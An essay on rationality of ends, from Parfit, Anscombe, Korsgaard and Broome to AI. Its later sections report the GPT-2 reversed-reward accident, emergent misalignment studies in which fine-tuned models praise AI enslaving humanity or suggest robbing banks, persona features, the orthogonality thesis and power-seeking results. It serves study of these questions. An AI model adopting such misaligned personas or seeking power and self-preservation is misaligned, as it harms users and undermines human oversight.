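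It is hard to give a consistent description of someone who seeks pain for its own sake. If he wants the pain to stop as soon as it starts, he will spend today arranging it and tomorrow trying to escape, like the Tuesday man at midnight. If he still wants it while it lasts, it may not be as bad for him as ordinary pain, as with Indy. Perhaps he could dislike the pain and stay anyway, as a marathon runner hates the feeling in her legs at mile 20 but keeps going, except that he would stay for the pain itself and not for something else that mattered more to him.

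If that description is coherent, we know exactly what he is trying to get and could predict his behaviour as easily as anyone else's. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we would look hard for another explanation first. But if we had to accept this one, "irrational end" seems a better description than "no end at all", and this person is harder for a Humean to defend than the man with the odd attitude to Tuesdays.

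### A saucer of mud and a room full of radios

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. We would try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps it is a symbol to him, or he finds it delightful, or he wants something to call his own. If he says no to every suggestion, we don't understand him.

Anscombe thought that to want something, in the full sense, a person must see it as desirable in some respect, though that respect needn't be a good one. She found Satan's "Evil be thou my good", from *Paradise Lost*, intelligible because Satan can tell us what he sees as good about it, namely that he remains free and refuses to submit. Her complaint about the man who wants a saucer of mud is that he hasn't told us what his end is, whereas Parfit's complaint about the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is that his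 end is a bad one.

A Humean can reply that explanations of this kind always run out. A woman may say she swims because it's pleasant, and if we ask why she wants something pleasant, she will think we are being silly. Anscombe agrees that the questions stop there. But why may they stop at pleasure and not at mud? Part of the answer is surely a fact about us, that we all know what it is like to enjoy something and few of us have longed for mud. Suppose the man digs his own mud, keeps it out of the sun, and is upset when someone washes the saucer. We would probably come to accept that he wants it, even if we never learned why.

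Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, even though he doesn't want to hear anything. Quinn doubted that this disposition gives the man even a weak reason to turn a radio on. He was attacking the view that a desire is just a tendency to act in a certain way, and that this tendency makes it rational to act on the desire. If a bare tendency gives the radio man no reason to act, he argued, it can't be what gives the rest of us our reasons.

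Quinn's short description leaves open whether the radio man has an end at all. If he buys batteries, searches cupboards for more radios, and would leave one off in order to turn on two, then he wants radios to be on, and we could write his utility function as the number of radios playing. If his hand just goes to the switch whenever he passes a silent radio, and he never thinks about radios otherwise, the movement is more like a sneeze, and he has no end that could be called irrational.

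Humeans can also say that Quinn has described something less than a desire. People who want something usually think about it, look forward to it, and are disappointed if they don't get it. If we give the radio man these feelings, he becomes an eccentric hobbyist, and few people think hobbyists have no reason to pursue their hobbies. Silent radios might also distress him, which would give him a reason to turn them on. Parfit says something similar about claustrophobia. A person who knows she is in no danger may have an irrational desire to leave a small room, but her intense dislike of being there gives her a reason to leave.

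A follower of Quinn will object that this reply adds enjoyment or distress, and that these were providing the reason all along. But enjoyment and distress are facts about the man's own mind, so a Humean can accept this. The objection would rule out only the crudest version of the Humean view, on which any tendency to act counts as a desire.

### Korsgaard on taking the means

If a bare tendency can't make an act rational, we might wonder why having an end makes it rational to take the means. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that instrumental rationality can't be the only kind. She thought we are required to take the means to an end only if something makes the end itself binding on us.

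Her argument starts from the idea that nobody can be subject to a requirement they can't break. In one of her examples, Howard is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but he refuses because he has a horror of injections. We would like to say that he is irrational, since he wants a long life and won't take the means to it. But if a person's end is just whatever he wants most when he acts, then Howard's end is to avoid the needle, and he does avoid it. On this account he can't fail to pursue his end, just as nobody could minimise their own utility on Samuelson's definition of preference.

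We can fault Howard only if we say that a long life is still his end, although he now wants something else more. Korsgaard argues that we must then treat the long life as something he has reason to pursue, not just something he happens to want. Otherwise he could escape any criticism by dropping the end. Following Kant, she holds that a person who adopts an end commits herself to it, and so makes it a kind of law for herself.

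Hume might have found no fault with Howard. One of the two faults he recognised is choosing the wrong means through a mistake about causes and effects, and Howard doesn't make that mistake, because he knows what the injections would do.

Most Humeans want to criticise Howard, and they can start by separating what people want from what they do. Howard may care more about reaching eighty than about avoiding needles, as he would say himself when calm, and still flinch in the clinic. He has then failed by his own standard, so Humeans can criticise him without telling him what to want. Korsgaard could fairly ask why his attitude when calm should count for more than his attitude in the clinic. Replying that he cares more about reaching eighty only partly answers her, because in the clinic he doesn't seem to.

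A better reply uses Broome's instrumental requirement, which forbids only a combination of attitudes. The traveller who intends to visit Venice but doesn't intend to buy the ticket can satisfy the requirement by deciding to buy it or by giving up on Venice, so the requirement applies even if nothing obliges the traveller to go. Similarly, it is irrational to believe both that a shop is open and that it is shut, even if there is no evidence either way.

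In *Practical reason*, Broome also argues that philosophers often confuse rationality with *normativity*, which concerns what people have reason to do. Suppose a man intends to poison his uncle. He believes that he must buy arsenic to do it, and that he won't buy it unless he intends to, but he doesn't intend to buy it. His attitudes don't fit together, but it hardly follows that he has a reason to buy arsenic. If rationality only requires that his attitudes fit together, the instrumental requirement needs less than Korsgaard argues.

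This reply seems right about someone who still has the end, but it is less satisfying about someone who drops every aim as soon as it becomes tiresome. She gives up Italian when she reaches the verbs, then takes up the cello and quits when her fingers hurt. She never intends an end without intending the means, yet she seems to be bad at running her life. A Humean could criticise her only for frustrating some more lasting desire, such as the wish to be good at something, and she may have no such desire.

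### Broome on which outcomes count as different

Broome gives Humeans one of their best replies to Korsgaard, though he disagrees with them. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the *extreme Humean* says that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. The *moderate Humean* agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who accepts the axioms of expected utility and will accept any utility function that satisfies them is a moderate Humean. Broome argues that this moderate position is unstable.

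In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument around Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome and prefers Rome to mountaineering, but he chooses mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences therefore seem circular.

Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have been up a mountain. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome has no such drawback. So for him there are four outcomes and not three:

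| Outcome | Value to Maurice |
|---|---|
| Home, when he could have gone to Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, when he could have gone mountaineering | 1 |

These numbers account for all three of his choices, so his preferences are no longer circular. The same step removed the apparent inconsistency in the choices of the polite guest who never takes the largest slice.

Broome leaves open whether Maurice is irrational, but asks what prevents everyone else from using the same excuse. If any difference can split an outcome in two, every circle of preferences disappears and transitivity forbids nothing. He suggests two ways to limit the splitting. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people split outcomes however they like, but require them to be indifferent between the results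 unless something makes a preference rational. Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean denies. So the moderate Humean must either give up the consistency tests and become an extreme Humean, or stop being a Humean.

The argument applies to the man who prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday. His utility function was consistent because the description of each outcome included the day. Suppose we agree with Parfit that the day can't make it rational to prefer one pain to another, and we count outcomes as different only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday are then the same outcome. The man ranks this outcome above mild pain on Wednesday when it comes on Tuesday, and below it when it comes on Wednesday, so his preferences are inconsistent. Whether he violates the axioms therefore depends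 on whether we count the day as a difference between outcomes, which the axioms don't specify.

In 1996 James Dreier proposed a way out for the moderate Humean, which Mamou discusses. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares how staying at home compares with the particular alternative. The test is an impossible choice between going mountaineering and having the kind of day at home that Maurice has when the alternative is Rome. If he would choose the day at home, his fear of looking cowardly explains his circular preferences, and he is rational. If he had never noticed the circle, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational. Transitivity then rules out some preferences, and which ones it rules out depends on what Maurice cares about rather than on what he ought to care about.

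Mamou objects that the test can fail sensible people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She therefore splits Rome into two outcomes. She prefers mountaineering to a day at home whatever else was on offer, so she fails the test designed for Maurice. Dreier could ask about every outcome instead of just one, though Mamou thinks it is too much to expect people to compare so many impossible pairs. That complaint seems minor, since we would need to ask only when someone's choices formed a cycle.

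Mamou himself replies that Broome expects the consistency tests to do something they were never meant to do. Decision theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can say either that three outcomes cover everything he cares about, in which case his preferences are irrational, or that it takes four, in which case they are fine, but not both. Finding the right description is a separate task that comes first.

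Mamou illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that will save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But when the choice is between 400 people dying and a one-third chance that nobody dies, most prefer to gamble. Saving 200 out of 600 leaves 400 dead, so the two choices are numerically the same. Calling these subjects inconsistent, as economists usually do, assumes that "saved" and "not dead" mean the same to them and that they care only about the numbers.

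Mamou admits that a Humean might still lose the argument at the earlier stage of choosing how to describe the outcomes. Dreier's approach seems the most promising way to win it. He lets the agent's actual concerns decide which outcomes are different. Maurice then still violates transitivity if he hasn't thought about it, but someone who really cares about a difference between the outcomes doesn't, however pointless that difference is. The Tuesday man cares a great deal about what day it is, so a moderate Humean has to count agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday as different outcomes for him, and accept that he can rationally book the operation.

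## A language model trained with its reward reversed

Parfit's man who wants to be in pain is imaginary, but in 2019 researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a real system to do the opposite of what they intended. The system was GPT-2, a *language model*, which continues text by repeatedly picking a likely next word. They wanted it to write cheerful prose, but after they changed their code, it learned to write what human raters liked least.

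### A training run that nobody watched

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and the accident. GPT-2 wrote four short continuations of a passage from a book, and a human rater picked the most positive and happy one. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict how much raters would like any continuation. The researchers then adjusted GPT-2 so that its text got higher predicted ratings. When training went as planned, raters preferred the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time.

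Predicted ratings alone make a poor objective. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on an automatic rating and nothing else, it stopped writing English and produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* also argues that the standard approach of maximising reward is flawed for language models, because the variety of their text collapses. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from normal text:

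R − βD.

Here R is the predicted rating, D measures the drift, and β sets how heavily drift counts. For a continuation y of a passage x,

D = log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model writes y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model does. If the tuned model is ten times as likely to write some sentence, D is about 2.3. For cheerful text the researchers aimed for an average D of 10, which means that a typical continuation became about 22,000 times as likely as before.

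A bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Training therefore favoured text that would get low ratings but stayed close to natural language. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its sentiment was positive. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the starting passage was innocent.

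OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest a safeguard like the cord that stops the production line in a Toyota factory, so that any rater could halt the training.

### Reversing the whole formula or only the rating

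It sounds odd that reversing the penalty as well kept the text fluent. The explanation makes sense if "the reward" means the whole formula. Reversing all of it gives

−(R − βD) = −R + βD,

which rewards drift. If the bug also reversed the penalty inside the brackets, the result is

−(R + βD) = −R − βD.

The two reversals of the penalty cancel, so drift still costs the model something, and only the rating has changed sign.

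Suppose GPT-2 could continue a passage in just four ways, and let β be 1. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best policy under the ordinary formula multiplies each original probability by e raised to the power R/β, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Reversing only the rating changes R to −R in that rule.

| Continuation | Original probability | Rating R | Best policy for R − D | Best policy for −R − D | Best policy for −R + D |
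|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 20% | 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Neutral | 79% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| Offensive | 1% | −6 | Almost 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001% | 0 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 100% |

In the last column, the model now gains by drifting as far as it can from the original model, so its best policy is to write the same thing every time. If it always writes the offensive text, it gets 6 for the bad rating and 4.6 for the drift, or 10.6 in total. If it always writes gibberish, it gets nothing for the rating but 13.8 for the drift, because the original model almost never wrote gibberish. The real GPT-2 could choose among vastly more strings, many of them far less likely than one in a million, so the incentive to write gibberish would be much stronger.

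A half-reversed chess program is bad at both winning and losing, but GPT-2 stayed articulate because only half of this formula was reversed. Reversing the whole formula gives −R + βD, which rewards gibberish. A model that produced gibberish would therefore also have succeeded at its objective, though we would be tempted to say it had lost its ability to write. The raters judged only the mood of the text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic, so the fluent English that looks like part of the model's competence was partly a result of the objective.

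The training procedure seems to have worked as well as usual, and the run failed only in relation to what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues give no measurements of the faulty run, so this rests on their description, but a model could hardly write the most disliked kind of text every time if the training weren't working.

GPT-2 was meant to write happy prose. With its reward reversed, it wrote pornography rather than the sad prose one might expect, because the rating instructions had put pornography at the bottom of the scale. The bottom of a scale matters little when a model is trained towards the top, so designers have little reason to think about it until a minus sign in the reward makes it the target.

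Researchers have also reversed the aim of a drug-design program on purpose. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was preparing a conference talk on how people might misuse such software. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors took a program that normally looked for non-toxic drugs and used its toxicity predictions to look for toxic molecules instead. It proposed deadly ones within six hours. As Giving Compass points out, any system accurate enough to find safe drugs will also be good at finding dangerous ones.

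### Insecure code and advice to rob a bank

In both cases the researchers had written the objective down separately, so they could reverse it with a small change. A trained language model contains no such formula. Whatever it has in place of goals is stored in the same millions or billions of numbers, called *weights*, as its knowledge of English, so it is much less obvious where to put a minus sign.

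Some evidence comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply containing code with a security flaw. According to Nature Asia, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave *misaligned* answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, and Nature Asia reports that they found it in several models.

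They also ran two controls. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code had no such effect. In the other control, they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). If GPT-4o had only learned how to write flawed code, the reason for writing it shouldn't have mattered. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would provide such code without a warning.

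A dual agent, which seeks punishment as skilfully as the original seeks reward, would do badly at everything. The tuned GPT-4o still answered about 80% of the unrelated questions acceptably, so this is hardly a clean reversal. But the change did extend beyond code, which one would not expect if a model stored a separate aim for each task and training had altered only one of them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report an experiment closer to the 2019 accident in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, on questions about code, health, law and car maintenance. One automatic grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. Every model except the one rewarded for bad health advice eventually earned close to the maximum reward. The models rewarded for inaccurate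 answers became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions as training went on.

The same training method worked for nearly all of the reversed graders, as it had for the reversed GPT-2. But the models became less coherent later in training, so Wang and colleagues had to use earlier versions, in which less than 5% of answers were incoherent. Giving bad advice is also easier than getting every answer wrong on a true–false test, because an open question has many more wrong answers than right ones. A high score from the reversed grader therefore isn't good evidence that a model knew the right answer and avoided it.

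The same team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of bad advice about health, law, careers, money and other subjects. One model, fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects didn't become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, perhaps partly because the obvious kind made models more likely to give absurd answers, which the team counted as incoherent.

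### How much ability the models keep

We need a measure of competence to say that training changed a model's aims but not its competence. Many studies report *coherence*, usually scored by another language model. Wang and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and others in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent. But coherence is a weak test of ability. The instructions for one such judge, printed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent.

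Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that few studies check a broad range of abilities, though they acknowledge that Betley and colleagues found little drop on some standard tests. They also scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless text, about unpopular tastes in art or excrement, 4.5% to 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A low rate may therefore show only that unusual training data disrupts a model.

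Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give a more careful comparison. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they measured how far the rate rose as a fraction of how far it could have risen:

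Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

If a model's rate of deception went from 20% to 60%, for example, Δ would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Separate tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions measured ability. The table gives averages over the datasets, with changes in ability and coherence in percentage points.

| Model | Δ, all behaviours | Change in ability | Change in coherent answers |
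|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Twelve of the datasets had a matching control with the same questions but good answers, and training on these controls produced almost no misalignment. So most of the change came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

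Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B are the best evidence that conduct can get worse while ability stays the same, since both behaved noticeably worse and did slightly better on the tests. Ministral changed the most, but it is weaker evidence because it also lost the most ability. A model with less knowledge will give more false answers even without being deceptive. All the models also gave fewer coherent answers, though the last two barely changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

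Their results are also evidence against explaining the misalignment by a single reversed sign. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in different ways. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0% on Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions, but it increased discrimination by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

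### A bad character or a weakened good one

Wang and colleagues think that a language model learns from text to imitate many characters, including villains and people who give sarcastic advice. In their view, training the model on bad advice about cars makes a character who would give such advice more prominent, and that character then gives bad advice about money too. Some of the reasoning models wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

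To test this, the team looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after training on bad advice. One pattern normally appeared when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar result with a small group of patterns that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

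These experiments suggest that a model's behaviour has some internal controls that researchers can adjust separately, but they don't show that these controls encode a goal. A character can be nasty without having any particular goal, and most of the tests count harmful answers to single questions rather than checking whether a model pursues a goal over many steps.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour from earlier training. The model would then misbehave because it had lost that behaviour rather than because it had gained a new aim. Wang and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary one. But the result with harmless text about art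 and excrement fits this explanation fairly well, since the text doesn't obviously suggest any villain.

The damage is easy to repair, whichever explanation is right. After Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code, using 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using 120 examples of good health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. This resembles correcting a reversed sign, because 120 examples could hardly teach a model good conduct from scratch. But even after longer retraining, the model given health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code, so its general conduct had recovered further than its coding.

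Keeping the narrow habit while avoiding the broad change seems to be harder. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to find a model that learned its narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This may be because a model can change its whole character more easily than it can learn to misbehave on one topic. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) attributes this explanation to Anna Soligo and others. The same paper cites Julian Minder and others, who argue that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in ordinary data. If they are right, aims and abilities may be easier to separate under normal training than these experiments suggest.

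A correction can raise a model's honesty score without removing all of its misaligned behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted its internal activity in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. The honesty score rose to 79.4%, but 24.2% of the model's answers to other questions were still misaligned. If a single sign had controlled the model's conduct, correcting it should have fixed those answers too.

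## The paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis

Training on bad answers made some language models behave noticeably worse while their scores on tests of ability barely changed. Philosophers had already raised a similar question by asking whether a machine far cleverer than people could have any possible goal. The usual example is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were clever enough, it might turn the whole planet, including the people on it, into paperclips without making any error in reasoning.

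### A thesis about intelligence and goals

The claim that such an agent is possible follows from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that an agent with more or less any *final goal*, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, could have more or less any level of intelligence. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. One point might be an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, and another an AI that calculates the digits of pi for ever.

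Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent has a goal only if that goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, and this connection may require some intelligence. An intelligent agent that can alter its own mind might also soon lose its intelligence if it urgently wants to be stupid.

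Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to include having reasonable goals. Parfit, for example, describes a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom says he needn't decide whether this man is irrational. The man could still be excellent at predicting, planning and choosing means, and so highly intelligent. A paperclip maximiser might likewise be irrational in Parfit's sense and still outwit everyone.

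Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would want to act on them, an AI might plan superbly while lacking the ability to grasp them. Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. If some beliefs can motivate, an agent might still have a desire strong enough to override them, or become extremely intelligent without acquiring them.

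This makes the thesis easier to defend, since followers of Hume and of Parfit can both accept it. But we can't use it to decide whether rationality belongs to the procedure or to the objective, because the definition of intelligence leaves out the part of rationality that the two groups disagree about.

### Possible, easy to build, likely

People can easily confuse the claim that agents with strange goals are possible with two stronger claims: that such agents are as easy to build as any others, and that we are likely to meet them. A satnav that always finds the longest route without repeating a town is possible, but for a large map it would be much harder to build than an ordinary one, because longest routes are so hard to find. A satnav that says "left" whenever it should say "right" would be as easy to build as an ordinary one. We are unlikely to find either on sale, because hardly anyone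 would buy one.

Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. He says it doesn't follow that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent AI an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people. He expects it would be simpler to build an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi than one whose goals match what humans want.

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict which goals an AI is likely to have. If its designers are competent, it will probably have the goal they chose. If they copy a human brain in detail, the copy may inherit human motives. If we know nothing about its final goal, we can still ask which subgoals would help with almost any final goal.

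*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend a claim about what is possible and then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues from the thesis alone, since something can be possible but too unlikely to plan for. But the claim about possibility is still useful against someone who says that a superintelligent machine would automatically be kind, since that person thinks a cruel one can't exist.

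### An argument from the minus sign

One short argument for the orthogonality thesis reverses the sign of a reward function. Suppose a highly capable planner accepts any reward function R and finds a good way to obtain that reward. If we give it −R instead, it can use the same knowledge of the world and the same search methods. The result is an equally capable agent with the opposite goal.

A highly capable AI could run a hospital to maximise the number of patients who recover, using its knowledge of which drug would save each one. If its objective were instead to minimise recoveries, it could use the same knowledge to choose which drug to withhold. Anyone who thinks that great intelligence guarantees kindness has to explain why the second AI couldn't exist, or why it would be less intelligent than the first.

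The minus sign alone pairs each goal with its opposite. The opposite of a paperclip maximiser is an AI that minimises the number of paperclips, not one that loves humanity. To get from a kind AI to a paperclip maximiser, we need the stronger assumption that the planner accepts any reward.

The argument also assumes that the goal is a separate input. This is true of the investment program and of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score. It is doubtful for a trained language model. No line of code specifies the model's goal, and training it on insecure code can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. But the claim about possibility requires only one highly intelligent system with a separate goal. A critic would have to argue that nobody could ever build one, and the design of today's models is only weak evidence for that.

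Another assumption is that **both goals are equally cheap to evaluate and pursue**. Evaluating them costs almost the same, since a computer that can work out R needs one more step to work out −R. Pursuing them can differ a great deal. A hospital finds it much easier to lose patients than to save them. An AI that wants no paperclips could melt down every one it finds, whereas one that wants as many as possible never finishes. (The first might not finish either. Bostrom describes an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, having made them, keeps checking its count because it has nothing better to do. An AI that wants none might keep searching for one it had missed.)

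Such differences barely weaken the argument, because equally intelligent agents needn't be equally successful. Goals about the agent's own mind are a bigger problem. If R rewards an AI for becoming wiser, −R rewards it for becoming more foolish. Both AIs start with the same ability, but the second loses its ability by succeeding. Bostrom makes an exception for such an agent, one that wants to be stupid, and an AI that wants to stop existing is a similar case.

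Finally, the argument assumes that **we can measure ability without looking at the goal**. The signed Legg–Hutter score would give the reversed hospital AI a negative intelligence, though its absolute value would rate the two machines equally. Bostrom's definition allows this kind of measurement, since a forecast of who will recover is accurate or inaccurate whatever the forecaster wants. Aristotle's practical wisdom doesn't, because it includes having good ends. Defining intelligence as practical wisdom would make the reversed machine unintelligent, but no less dangerous to patients.

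If these assumptions hold, the argument establishes that agents with opposite goals are equally possible. It also partly supports the claim that they are equally easy to build. Once someone has built the good hospital AI with its goal in a separate file, they could turn it into the bad one by changing a single character, as OpenAI's accident with GPT-2 suggests. But the argument compares only R with −R. It implies that an AI that wants people to suffer would be about as hard to specify as one that wants them to flourish. It doesn't show whether either would be harder to specify than an AI that wants paperclips.

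The sign-reversal argument doesn't support the claim that agents with reversed objectives are likely. People build hospitals to cure patients, so a hospital AI with a reversed objective would probably come from a mistake or from malice, and we can't infer how common those are from the mathematics of signs.

### Why minimisers also stay alive

Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with another, *instrumental convergence*, which says that certain subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that wants paperclips can usually make more of them if it continues to exist, acquires resources and doesn't let anyone change its goal. The same seems true of an agent that wants digits of pi. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that even agents that minimise their utility tend to seek power.

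Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser chooses | Minimiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Apple |
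| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple | Death |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry | Death |

The maximiser and the minimiser each stay alive in four of the six cases. They die in different cases, but the totals have to match, because swapping the 10 and the 0 turns each row of the table into another row.

Survival wins in most cases because it leads to two outcomes and death to only one. More generally, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many arrangements of the utilities favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The result covers any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. For example, an agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two of the six cases and has an even chance in the other four. The result doesn't cover an agent that runs into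 the ghost whatever the utilities are.

Turner and Tadepalli call going right a form of power-seeking because it keeps Pac-Man alive, and a living Pac-Man has more options than a dead one. If they are correct, an observer who sees an AI protecting itself learns very little about whether it is maximising or minimising.

The result counts arrangements of utilities, so it doesn't give the probability that an AI will protect itself. Designers don't assign utilities at random, and the actual probability may be much higher or much lower than the count suggests.

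The count also depends on what the utilities are assigned to. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins with five possible moves. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is down the ladder. If utilities are assigned to the moves themselves, most assignments favour one of the other four moves, and the player dies. If they are assigned to the outcomes the player can reach later, most favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider aiming an agent at later outcomes more useful in practice, and also more worrying.

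Turner and Tadepalli also connect a system's ability with the range of goals it can serve. An older learning method called DQN never gets out of the first room of the game, so no choice of rewards can make it collect treasure further on. A method that explores better can learn to collect whichever items earn the most. They speculate that more impressive methods are often impressive because people can aim them at more outcomes. This would make it more plausible that a highly capable planner can be used with many different rewards. But they caution that the reward used in training needn't become the trained system's goal, so reversing the reward might not produce an AI with the opposite goal.

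### Two senses of intelligence

Many people use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) set out the argument with two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens our existence.

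They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns *general intelligence*, like that of humans but greater. The premise about goals concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People with general intelligence can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, so a machine that surpassed us in every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

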